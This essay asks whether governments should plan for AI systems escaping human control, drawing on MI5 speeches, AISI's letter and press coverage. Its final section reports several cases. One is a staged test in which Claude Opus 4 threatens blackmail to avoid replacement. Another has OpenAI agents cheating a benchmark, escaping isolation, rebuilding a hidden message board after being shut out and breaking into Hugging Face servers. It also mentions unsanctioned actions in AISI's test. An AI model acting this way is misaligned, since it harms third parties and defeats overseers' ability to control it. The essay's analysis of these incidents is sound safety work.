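# Should governments plan for AI systems escaping human control? "Hollywood" scenarios and realistic harms

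## What do officials mean by "Hollywood" scenarios and by loss of control?

Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct, stop or contain it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced this worry early in the history of computing, but governments took it up much later. In November 2023 the countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park signed a declaration that named both "intentional misuse" of AI and "unintended issues of control", according to a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026. On 16 October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, raised the subject in his annual speech on threats to the country.

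Most of that speech, available in full in Hull & Humber Chamber's *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025), dealt with terrorism and with Russia, Iran and China. McCallum came to AI near the end, starting with people who misuse it. He said that would-be terrorists already try to use it to produce propaganda, research weapons and scout targets, and that hostile states use it to manipulate elections and sharpen their cyberattacks. His own officers use it too, for instance to pick out the one photograph with a gun in it. He then turned to "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control", a future risk that he thought MI5 should start to scope out.

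McCallum immediately added a disclaimer. Mindful of "hype and scare-mongering", he promised to choose his words carefully and said, "I am not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios." He called himself a tech optimist on the whole. He closed by saying that AI "may never 'mean' us harm", but that it would be "reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm".

McCallum gave no example, date or probability, and he did not name a film. Holden (2025), reporting the speech for Reuters, cited *The Terminator*, in which an AI system becomes self-aware and tries to wipe out humanity. The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025) opened with "rogue" AI despite McCallum's disclaimer. McCallum declined to forecast such scenarios but did not call them impossible, and he was asking for preparation, which does not depend on a forecast. MI5 returned to the subject in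 a speech in October 2026.

He said that MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute (AISI) ought to be thinking about all this. MI5 protects the United Kingdom against threats to national security. GCHQ intercepts and analyses adversaries' communications and looks after the country's cyber security, according to the College for National Security's *Guide to the UK National Security Community 2025* (2025). GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre deals with nationally significant cyber incidents and helps businesses and citizens defend themselves. The government launched AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. AISI tests frontier models, the most capable general AI models at any given time, and studies ways to make them safer. It now sits in the Cabinet Office, after a reorganisation that the government announced in July 2026.

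The *Security Service Act 1989*, which sets out MI5's job, lists particular threats that all have people behind them: espionage, terrorism, sabotage, the agents of foreign powers and attempts to overthrow parliamentary democracy. An AI system acting without human direction is none of these, although the Act's general words about protecting national security look wide enough to cover it.

### The basic terms

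McCallum's "autonomous AI systems" are what the industry calls AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can carry out many steps without a person directing each one. A chatbot asked about trains to Leeds gives you the times, while an agent may also buy the ticket with a stored card and put the journey in your calendar. When an agent takes these steps alone, people may lose the chance to stop one of them.

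Misuse is harm done by a person who deliberately uses AI as a tool. When a fraudster gets a chatbot to write a hundred convincing fake letters from a bank, for example, the chatbot is doing exactly what its user wants.

Misalignment is AI behaviour that conflicts with what the system's developers or users intend. Suppose a shop rewards its AI customer-service agent for closing complaints quickly, and the agent learns to close complaints that nobody has solved. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this cause of misalignment, among others, in which the goal set for a system only roughly matches what people want. An AI system can also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

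Misalignment is only one route to loss of control. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit, distinguishes a passive pathway from an active one.

In passive loss of control, people stop really overseeing an AI system. Its decisions may be too fast, complex or opaque to check, or people may simply trust them. Competition may also push an organisation to delegate more than it would like. For example, a lender's staff might be responsible for approving the loans its AI recommends. At first they check every case. But the checks rarely change anything, the system grows more complicated, and rival lenders start to decide in seconds, so they check less. After some years, the staff can still overrule the AI but no longer know enough about its decisions to judge when they should.

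Some evidence supports the psychology behind this story. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. In a clinical study, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. These findings are about individuals doing single tasks, and they don't show whether whole institutions drift in the same way. Researchers have studied passive loss of control much less than the active kind.

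In active loss of control, the AI system's own behaviour undermines human oversight. For example, an agent with a long job to finish overnight might switch off a monitoring program that keeps interrupting it. The usual concern is that this would happen without anyone wanting it, but a person could also cause it deliberately by instructing a capable system to resist interference and ignore later requests to stop. That person might act out of malice, to shield the system from outsiders, or even on principle. One founding figure of modern machine learning, whom the *International AI Safety Report* quotes without naming, has argued that "we should not resist succession" by AI.

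### How much control, and for how long?

Definitions of loss of control differ widely in how bad things must get before the term applies. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a much lower bar, covering risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public information, sets a still lower bar, under which even a chatbot getting round one of its guardrails is technically a case.

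A minister who tells Parliament that loss of control is hypothetical and an engineer who has already dealt with an instance of it could both be right, because they may mean different things by the term. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns of this kind of confusion as more policymakers take up the subject.

There is a decent case for the high bar. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts it on the ground that catastrophes need a different kind of response, and a different urgency, from lesser failures. That seems right for a team writing the emergency plan for a catastrophe, but it is less helpful to a government still deciding whether it needs a plan, because small, recoverable failures are the only ones anyone has been able to study. Under the wide definition, loss of control is a matter of degree. It may last an hour or be permanent, and it may affect one company's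 servers or a whole country.

### The film picture, one assumption at a time

The film-like scenario assumes that the machine is conscious and hostile, strikes suddenly, and wins outright, but loss of control can happen without any of these.

Researchers use words such as "deception" and "scheming", which sound like descriptions of a mind, but both editions of the international report define the relevant abilities by what a system does and the effects of its behavior, without assuming that it is conscious. In this sense, an AI system deceives if its outputs systematically produce false beliefs in people. A government can test for that without settling any question in the philosophy of mind.

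Loss of control doesn't require hostility either. One researcher imagines a machine whose sole goal is to fetch coffee. Even with nothing against its owner, a sufficiently capable version would have a reason to make itself hard to switch off, because "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". The same applies to most other goals, since a system can't reach its goal as reliably if an overseer can interfere. Some mathematical models support this argument. In them, most of the goals that a capable system might learn in training would lead it to undermine human control.

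This argument applies less well to real AI systems than the coffee machine example might suggest. Some of the key models assume, for simplicity, that every way of generalising from training is equally likely, which is false. They also rely on the idea of an AI system's "goals", which researchers do not understand well and cannot observe directly in today's general-purpose systems. The argument shows that control can fail without malice, but not how often it will.

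Loss of control can occur even if that argument is wrong. The lender's AI doesn't resist anyone, but the lender has still lost control of its lending. Even *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a paper about AI systems that seek power, allows that a merely unpredictable system could cause loss of control.

Loss of control also need not be sudden. The lender's staff lost it over years, and nobody could name the day it happened. Researchers distinguish "decisive" scenarios, which happen all at once, from "accumulative" ones, which build up gradually. A government that watches only for decisive scenarios could miss accumulative ones.

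Loss of control also may not end in the total AI victory of "Hollywood" scenarios. Computer viruses have spread in large numbers for decades, almost irreversibly, and the internet has not collapsed. AI systems outside anyone's control might likewise become a chronic and expensive nuisance. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* does not treat extinction or catastrophe as inevitable, even where regaining control is impossible.

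Some experts think AI could plausibly cause human extinction even if none of the four assumptions holds, with no awakening and no malice. They point out that humans have threatened other species by controlling the environment, without hating them. Several hundred AI researchers and developers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Other experts think such outcomes are implausible, either because AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The pathways from loss of control to catastrophe have been described only in broad terms, which is a reason to doubt confident claims on either side.

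Bengio and colleagues say that severe loss of control of the active kind requires three things: AI systems able to undermine control, a propensity to use that ability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The opportunity depends on ordinary decisions about which systems an agent can reach and what it has permission to do there. In February 2026 they judged that AI systems did not yet pose an immediate risk of such loss of control. They also noted that the length of task an agent could complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so a judgement like that goes out of date quickly.

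### Two questions in one phrase

The contrast between "Hollywood" and "realistic" dangers brings to mind the Terminator and a criminal with a chatbot. These examples differ in whether the AI system or a person causes the harm, and in whether the harm is extreme and unproven or limited and familiar. These are separate questions, and every combination of answers is possible.

| | Modest harm, with direct evidence or close parallels | Extreme harm, with only indirect evidence |
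|---|---|---|
| **Loss of control** | An agent switches off a monitoring program and carries on until an engineer notices | AI systems copy themselves to computers around the world and defeat every attempt to shut them down |
| **Misuse** | A fraudster uses AI to write convincing letters from a bank | A group uses AI to help engineer a pandemic |

Engineered pandemics and agents that switch off their monitors make up half of this table, and a debate about only films and fraudsters leaves them out. An engineered pandemic is as extreme as most disaster films, and the evidence that AI could help to cause one is indirect. Even so, several AI companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. If a lack of precedent were enough to dismiss a danger as "Hollywood", this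 one would be dismissed too. An agent that switches off its monitor is easy to overlook because it is too dull for a film.

The severity of a harm also does not always match the strength of the evidence for it. AI-assisted fraud, for example, is well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common it is or how much damage it does.

The rows also overlap. Someone who deliberately sets an AI system loose with instructions to resist shutdown has misused it, and the result is loss of control. In the passive cases, neither a person nor a machine plans any harm. The distinction still matters to an agency such as MI5. Investigators can watch a terrorist cell, deter it or arrest its members, but when an AI agent has disabled its own monitor, there may be nobody to arrest. The people best placed to stop it are the engineers who run it and the owners of the computers it runs on.

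## How do security officials warn about AI without sensationalism?

In *Director General Ken McCallum makes first public address*, McCallum (2020) told journalists that too much noise about terrorists and hostile states risks "giving oxygen to those who mean us harm", though he thought it healthy for the head of MI5 to offer a balanced view from time to time. This concern applies to terrorists, who want publicity, but not to an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, which gains nothing from it. The risk with AI is that people who have heard one exaggerated warning may ignore the officials' next one. But if officials say too little, ministers are unlikely to fund a plan for a danger that nobody has told them about.

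### The speech of October 2026

McCallum gave his next annual speech on 13 October 2026, a year after he declined to forecast "Hollywood movie scenarios". He again discussed people who misuse AI before he discussed AI itself. He said AI was "already supercharging" the contest between cyber attackers and defenders, and that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use it to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. According to the extracts in LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, he attached "greatest weight" to AI's potential to change the stakes on existing or even new biological weapons, a misuse he described as "not yet realised".

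Answering questions afterwards, McCallum described two biological dangers. AI might pass dangerous knowledge to unsophisticated people if its guardrails failed, or it might generate pathogens that nobody has seen before. He added that many terrorists had wanted such weapons for 25 years and had not found them easy to get. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Filippa Lentzos of King's College London considers well-resourced groups and states the more immediate concern, because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there" and does not supply materials, equipment or a means of delivery. McCallum's "greatest weight" is compatible with her view if he was weighing how bad the harm would be as well as how likely. He reasoned about bioweapons much as he had about loss of control in 2025, concluding that somebody should prepare for something that hasn't happened but could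 be very bad.

He turned only then to "the potential risks posed by AI itself", which he said people in the field call the alignment problem. He said that people have never before had to deal with "an actor which is smarter than we are". He called this "genuinely novel" and said it "deserves the serious attention it is getting, including in MI5".

McCallum's tone had changed. The long extracts that LBC and other outlets published contain no new disclaimer about films. Instead, he vouched for his own temperament: "My adrenaline thresholds are set pretty high; I'm not easy to alarm," as quoted in Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). In 2025 he had stressed that AI might never "mean" us harm, but now he spoke of an "actor" able to out-think us. That is closer to the picture in films, although an actor need not be conscious or hostile. He also sounded more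 urgent. MI5 has teams that study what Britain's adversaries might do over the next five years, and according to El Balad's *جهاز الأمن الداخلي البريطاني*, an Arabic account of Politico's reporting, he said AI was shrinking those timescales.

The substance of his warning about loss of control hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. He still said the danger deserved attention but gave no probability, date or example, so listeners learned nothing more about how likely it was.

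### One assessment for the whole government

McCallum used the speech to announce the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC), which MI5 had launched earlier in the year. The centre is part of MI5 and draws on experts from AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the National Crime Agency, which pursues serious and organised crime. Its job, he said, is to produce "all-source assessments which separate the bluster from the realities" (quoted in CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*). An all-source assessment combines all available evidence, including secret reports, laboratory tests and public information. MI5 already had two similar centres, one for terrorism and one for state threats.

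McCallum said that AITAC would give the government "a single version of the truth". Suppose a new model finds software flaws much faster than its predecessors. AISI might rate the danger from its own tests, the NCSC from the attacks it is handling, and the National Crime Agency from what it knows of criminals' plans. Each could be right about its own evidence and still reach a different conclusion. A minister could then pick the one that suits a decision already made, and the public would hear government bodies contradict one another. Both should happen less often if the specialists have to debate their differences first.

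The government, not AITAC, will decide how to respond, because the right response depends on money, law and what the country is willing to give up, and voters can remove ministers but not analysts. Analysts who also campaign for a policy may be tempted to slant their evidence. In 2002, for example, the British government published a dossier on Iraqi weapons to support its public case. Two years later, Lord Butler's review found that the dossier had not made the limits of the intelligence clear enough.

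A single version of the truth is harder to defend where experts disagree, as they do about loss of control. An agreed text can hide that disagreement and make ministers think there is more certainty than there is. AITAC would serve them better by recording dissent next to its main judgement. It is also not yet clear how much time AITAC will spend on loss of control. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026), the extremism expert Farah Pandith welcomed the centre, but her example was a propaganda bulletin that Islamic State supporters had produced with an AI-generated newsreader.

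Ministers appear to have heard a blunter message in private. Around the time of the speech, the heads of MI5, MI6 (the foreign intelligence service) and GCHQ briefed the Cabinet on threats to the country. Okaz's *الاستخبارات البريطانية*, an Arabic summary of a Times report, says McCallum told ministers that AI was the most important thing for them to think about. One minister compared the moment to the early stages of Covid and the 2008 financial crisis, when warning signs appeared and governments did too little.

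In his annual public speech, McCallum had named Russia as "aggressor number one" and left AI until near the end. The two messages can be reconciled, since a Cabinet has to rank threats and a speech audience does not. But if he does rank AI first, the public got a milder version. The evidence is thin, though, because it is one remark from a closed meeting, relayed through a newspaper and a translation. The briefing covered hostile states, terrorists and extremists who exploit AI, so the remark was not about loss of control alone. A minister, not an intelligence chief, made the comparison with Covid. The Times described the briefing as a roughly annual review of threats that was not prompted by any imminent danger.

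### From "doomsayers" to "highly uncertain"

In February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, also tried to sound sober, in his case by saying whom he disagreed with. "In the UK, we reject the doomsayers and the pessimists," he said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. In the same speech he renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a name he thought closer to what most people would expect such a body to do. He said it would not look into freedom of speech or bias. He gave examples of misuse that had already happened, including criminals who stole $25 million by impersonating bank officials with live deepfake video.

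Yet Kyle's list of what the institute's scientists were investigating included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and "how AI could undermine human control". He had changed the institute's name and the tone but kept the research. With his phrase, he dismissed a group of people without saying which evidence was weak. By December 2026 the government's own AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was expressing concern on Times Radio that AI might cause human extinction. The government had rejected doomsayers, so it needed to explain why a minister was now voicing a similar concern.

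AISI's directors took a different approach in November 2026, including their doubt in the warning itself. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities "could advance faster" than people's ability to supervise and restrain them if the world stays "on the current course". They were particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with little or no human involvement, and thought this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months".

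In their four-page letter, as summarised by Inc. Russia (2026), the directors also reported that Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. The directors listed what might slow progress, such as shortages of computing power and training data, and AI systems' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. They also admitted that many of the figures came from the developers' own internal estimates.

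The directors were much less tentative about safety than about their forecast. "Current safety techniques have significant limitations", they wrote, and there is "no reliable evidence" that these will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This claim is about what researchers have shown so far, and AISI is well placed to make it. Readers of the letter can see that it is better supported than the forecast, a distinction they could not draw from either of McCallum's speeches.

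The prime minister, Andy Burnham, read the hedged sentence aloud to a committee of MPs on 30 November. He told them that it was not "all doom" and that he didn't wish to be alarmist, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. But he also spoke of a tipping point, and his office led with the stronger language. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warns that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". That phrase implies there may be no way back, which goes further than the directors' main sentence. Five days later the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, went further still, speaking of "imminent recursive self-improvement" in a speech covered in CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

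Within a week, the same danger was described as having "come a lot closer", as a "dangerous tipping point" and as "imminent". All three phrases may well reflect a shared assessment, but the wording still differed after AITAC had been running for months.

### Testing the words against the probability yardstick

British intelligence analysts use a standard scale, the probability yardstick, to avoid vague words about likelihood. It assigns a range of percentages to each of seven expressions, and the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment maintains it.

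| Expression | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The yardstick has gaps between its ranges to make analysts choose between clearly different judgements and to discourage arguments over a percentage point or two. It covers only likelihood, so analysts separately report their confidence in a judgement, which depends on the quality of the evidence. For instance, an analyst might call an attack "likely" with low confidence if the judgement rested on one untested informant.

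AISI's main sentence does badly on this test. "Could" is not on the yardstick because it covers anything from a remote chance to a near certainty. "Highly uncertain" sounds like low confidence. The directors therefore expressed low confidence in a likelihood they never gave, and one reader may take them to mean 5% and another 60%. They also gave no date by which capabilities might outrun control, and did not say what would count as a change from "the current course".

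The NCSC has given a much more precise warning. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, it judged that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI-enabled tools to exploit known flaws in old technology, at scale, across critical national infrastructure. On the probability yardstick, "likely" means a 55–75% chance, and anyone can check in 2028 whether it happened.

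In AISI's defence, it is a research institute and was not writing an intelligence assessment. The NCSC can draw on a long record of cyberattacks, while there is no record of AI capabilities outrunning human control, so a percentage from AISI might imply precision that it does not have. However, intelligence analysts routinely use the yardstick for events with no close precedent, such as the fall of a particular regime, and a low-confidence rating exists for such cases. AISI could have written, with low confidence, that there was "a realistic possibility" of capabilities outrunning oversight by a named year. If that was its view, saying so would have told the prime minister more without giving more reason for alarm.

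Ministers also use the yardstick's words loosely. Narayan's phrase in LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* covers everything from 55% to certainty and gives no date. Even MI5's terrorism threat levels only partly match the yardstick. ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026) defines "severe" as an attack being "highly likely", which would mean 80–90% on the yardstick, but it gives no figures, and its "possible, but not likely" is not a yardstick expression.

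Giving a probability does not make a warning sober. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* set his claim beside Burnham's remark in Parliament that AI "poses risks to our national security". Hubinger's warning was much clearer because it gave an event, a probability and a timeframe, but it was still one person's judgement.

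### What reaches the public

Officials' careful wording helps the public only if news reports preserve it. Two outlets printed nearly the same report of McCallum's 2026 speech under very different headlines. LBC's headline focused on terrorists getting access to bioweapons, while Gibraltar Chronicle's *MI5 chief says ‘true whole-of-society effort’ needed to counter terror threats* focused on his call for resilience. In Romania, Adevărul's *Șeful MI5, avertisment care dă fiori* called the warning chilling in its headline, though the article kept his statement that the biological risk had not materialised. LBC's other report, *'In this new world, we should expect to be tested'* (2026), opened with a "seismic shock" similar to 9/11. McCallum had used those words for 9/11 itself, when he compared how MI5 changed then with how it needs to change now.

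Press coverage also understated AISI's doubt. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that the institute "believes, though is not certain", which is milder than "highly uncertain" but still conveys doubt. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* dropped the doubt and added "soon". The Danish headline of Fischer-Nielsen (2026), in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, described the letter as sending chills down spines. Sometimes the body of an article corrects its headline. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Pose 'Catastrophic Risks' to Global Security, MI6 Chief Warns* (2026) tied Metreweli's speech to "human extinction fears", then explained that she had not predicted human extinction.

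These few examples are not a survey of the coverage, but they suggest that journalists often include a speaker's hedges in the body of an article and seldom in the headline. Researchers have studied how headlines affect readers, though none of the studies below concerned AI.

Frightening messages have a modest effect on what people think and do. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers on fear appeals, with more than 27,000 participants. They found that, on average, such messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 of a standard deviation in the intended direction, and they found no circumstances in which the messages backfired. The appeals worked better when they also told people what they could do. Metreweli could tell the public to follow the NCSC's advice on preparing for cyber disruption. No official has comparable advice for a householder worried about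 an AI system escaping its developer, so frightening that householder achieves little. Warnings about loss of control are better aimed at ministers and developers, who can act on them.

False alarms can do serious damage. In a 2009 study of tornadoes in the United States between 1986 and 2004, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms, even after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths. The study was observational, but the natural explanation is that people ignored warnings. A tornado warning names a place and a time, so people can check whether it was right. A warning that AI "could" escape human control at some unstated date can never be shown to be a false alarm, which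 makes it safe for an official to give, but it also can't earn the trust that comes from having been right.

Officials may lose little trust by admitting uncertainty. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with a total of 5,780 participants, including one run on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numerical range. The experiments tested present facts, not forecasts, so they apply only loosely to AISI's letter. They offer some support for the directors' decision to admit doubt, but also some evidence against doing so without numbers.

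Readers also understand the yardstick's terms better when numbers accompany them. In 2014, David Budescu and colleagues found that people in 24 countries read the terms on a similar scale, used by the UN's climate panel, as closer to fifty-fifty than the scientists intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term reduced the error. A minister who says "highly likely" and means 80–90% should therefore give the figures too.

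### Does a disclaimer about films call up the film?

The problem with McCallum's 2025 line about Hollywood is that it made listeners think about killer robots even if they hadn't been. Some of the coverage shows this effect. Radio Azadi's *رییس استخبارات بریتانیا از "تهدید امنیتی" هوش مصنوعی هشدار داد* (2025) changed "Hollywood" to apocalyptic science fiction and described the plot of *The Terminator* in its next paragraph. *Британските шпиони започват операция „Изкуствен интелект“*, from the Bulgarian public broadcaster BNT, turned his promise not to exaggerate into a reason to worry by reporting that he had stressed that this was a real danger and not a science-fiction script.

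Psychologists have found something similar in the laboratory. In 1981, Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed people made-up headlines about political candidates. A headline denying that a candidate had links with the Mafia left a worse impression than a neutral one, though not as bad as an outright accusation did. In a better-known 1987 experiment, Wegner and colleagues told students not to think of a white bear and to ring a bell whenever they did. The students kept ringing the bell, and when they were later free to think of the bear, they thought of it more than students who had been free to do so from the start.

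In McCallum's defence, journalists had been illustrating stories about AI with the Terminator for years before he spoke and hardly needed his prompting. He seems to have left films out the following year, but Adler (2026) still wrote in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* that his speech "read like the script of a spy movie". The disclaimer also gave careful reporters something to quote. Without it, an article about "rogue" AI would have contained no sign that he was not predicting an uprising.

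Wegner's bear experiment suggests that a disclaimer works better when it offers a substitute image. Some of the students had a red Volkswagen to think of whenever the bear came to mind, and the bear troubled them less afterwards. When McCallum ruled out the Hollywood scenario in 2025, he offered no other picture, so his audience kept the one they had. He could have followed the denial with an ordinary case, such as an AI agent that switches off its own monitoring.

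## What have AI systems done against their operators' wishes?

Before 2026, most of the evidence that AI systems might act against their operators' wishes came from staged tests. In the best-known test, from May 2025, the AI company Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it access to the company's email. The emails showed that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The testers also prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions, according to Fortune (2025). In most runs, the model threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead.

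Anthropic later tested models from other developers as well. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that in a version with an invented executive called Kyle Johnson, Claude Opus 4 turned to blackmail in up to 96% of the relevant scenarios. The researchers had written a story with a motive, a secret and a deadline, in which blackmail was the obvious next step, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office.

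Models also became better at spotting such tests. In October 2025 Anthropic declined to publish full results for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model's output so often included remarks that the scenarios looked like tests. The company wrote that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real extreme situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, though its researchers have documented other failures, such as agents that altered records or hid a code change.

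AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 examined AI systems' ability to evade human control, not their inclination to do so. It found that some of the necessary capabilities were improving. On tests of the steps models would need to take to copy themselves to other computers, the best models' success rate rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The tasks were simplified, and AISI thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed.

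By the end of 2025, researchers had seen models misbehave in invented situations and do well on simplified tasks, but they had much less evidence about what capable agents would do to real people's computers.

### A scale of severity

The cases of 2026 vary widely, so it helps to compare them on a four-step scale: wrong output, unauthorised action, failed intervention and irreversible loss. An AI agent that handles a company's invoices produces a wrong output if it reports the wrong total, and takes an unauthorised action if it pays a bill without the required approval. If the accountant then cuts off its access and the payments continue, an intervention has failed. The loss is irreversible if the payments can never be stopped, or only at enormous cost.

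The scale measures how much control people have lost, not how much damage follows. An unauthorised action that harms nobody therefore ranks above a wrong output that kills people. The blackmail would have counted as an unauthorised action if Kyle Johnson had been a real person.

The table compares the three best-documented disclosures, all from 2026. The false police tip represents the wider set of actions that Anthropic reported in October.

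| | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | AISI's cyber test | Anthropic's false police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | July 2026 | 25–28 July 2026 | 18 July 2026 |
| **Were safeguards reduced?** | Yes | Yes | It was not a hacking test, but the instructions had a gap |
| **Was internet access intended?** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Who noticed, and how fast?** | Hugging Face, within days; OpenAI followed on 19 July | AISI, on the fourth day | Anthropic, after 72 days |
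| **Was anyone harmed?** | Agents broke into company servers and took private code | AISI found no real-world harm | The tip went to spam |
| **Could people still stop it?** | Yes, but an earlier fix had failed | Yes, within about an hour | It was over before anyone knew |
| **Step on the scale** | Failed intervention, later reversed | Unauthorised action | Unauthorised action, at the mild end |

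### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit software flaws, on several models. It had reduced their safeguards to learn the full extent of their abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but the isolation failed. Agents set up an unapproved message board, shared discoveries on it, got onto the internet and searched for the test's answers on other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

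An unreleased research model did most of this, though OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol took part. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into the systems of a customer of another cloud company and a user of a third service.

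This effort gained the agents nothing, because most of them already had the right answer, which they had found by cheating, and OpenAI's scoring did not check for a full solution. Some had read the public description of ExploitGym and concluded that an answer alone would not count, so they kept attacking Hugging Face in search of a full solution. The test also encouraged this persistence, because 198 of its 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

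In the written reasoning that models produce before they act, the agents often noted that something was wrong, but only some refused to take part. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then added, "Yet goal solution." Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it took as permission. An agent that refused to take part wrote, "Clearly unethical. We won't."

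People also had chances to stop the agents. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team removed the access it knew about and rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board and were back on the internet.

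That sequence puts the case on the third step of the scale, failed intervention, although the agents had not refused an order to stop. The security team was repairing a fault without knowing its cause, because the people who had seen the message board in May had not made its significance clear to those in charge in July. When OpenAI started shutting down the runs on 19 July, it succeeded, but by then the agents had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters and had read credentials for its security monitoring tool.

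Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, contained it, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI received an alert three days later. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company discovered its role only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled. It disclosed its part on 21 July. OpenAI had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

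The agents did limited damage. According to an account discussed by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they opened on Hugging Face was five datasets that seem to relate to the test. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. These findings come largely from the companies concerned. OpenAI commissioned an outside analysis from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but Fortune (2026) notes that it asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the missed warnings of May and June, as well as the last week, when the agents turned back towards OpenAI's own network.

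### AISI's own test

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI, the British government's AI testing body, had its own incident. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise comparing two simulated computer networks, where agents had to break in and find a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

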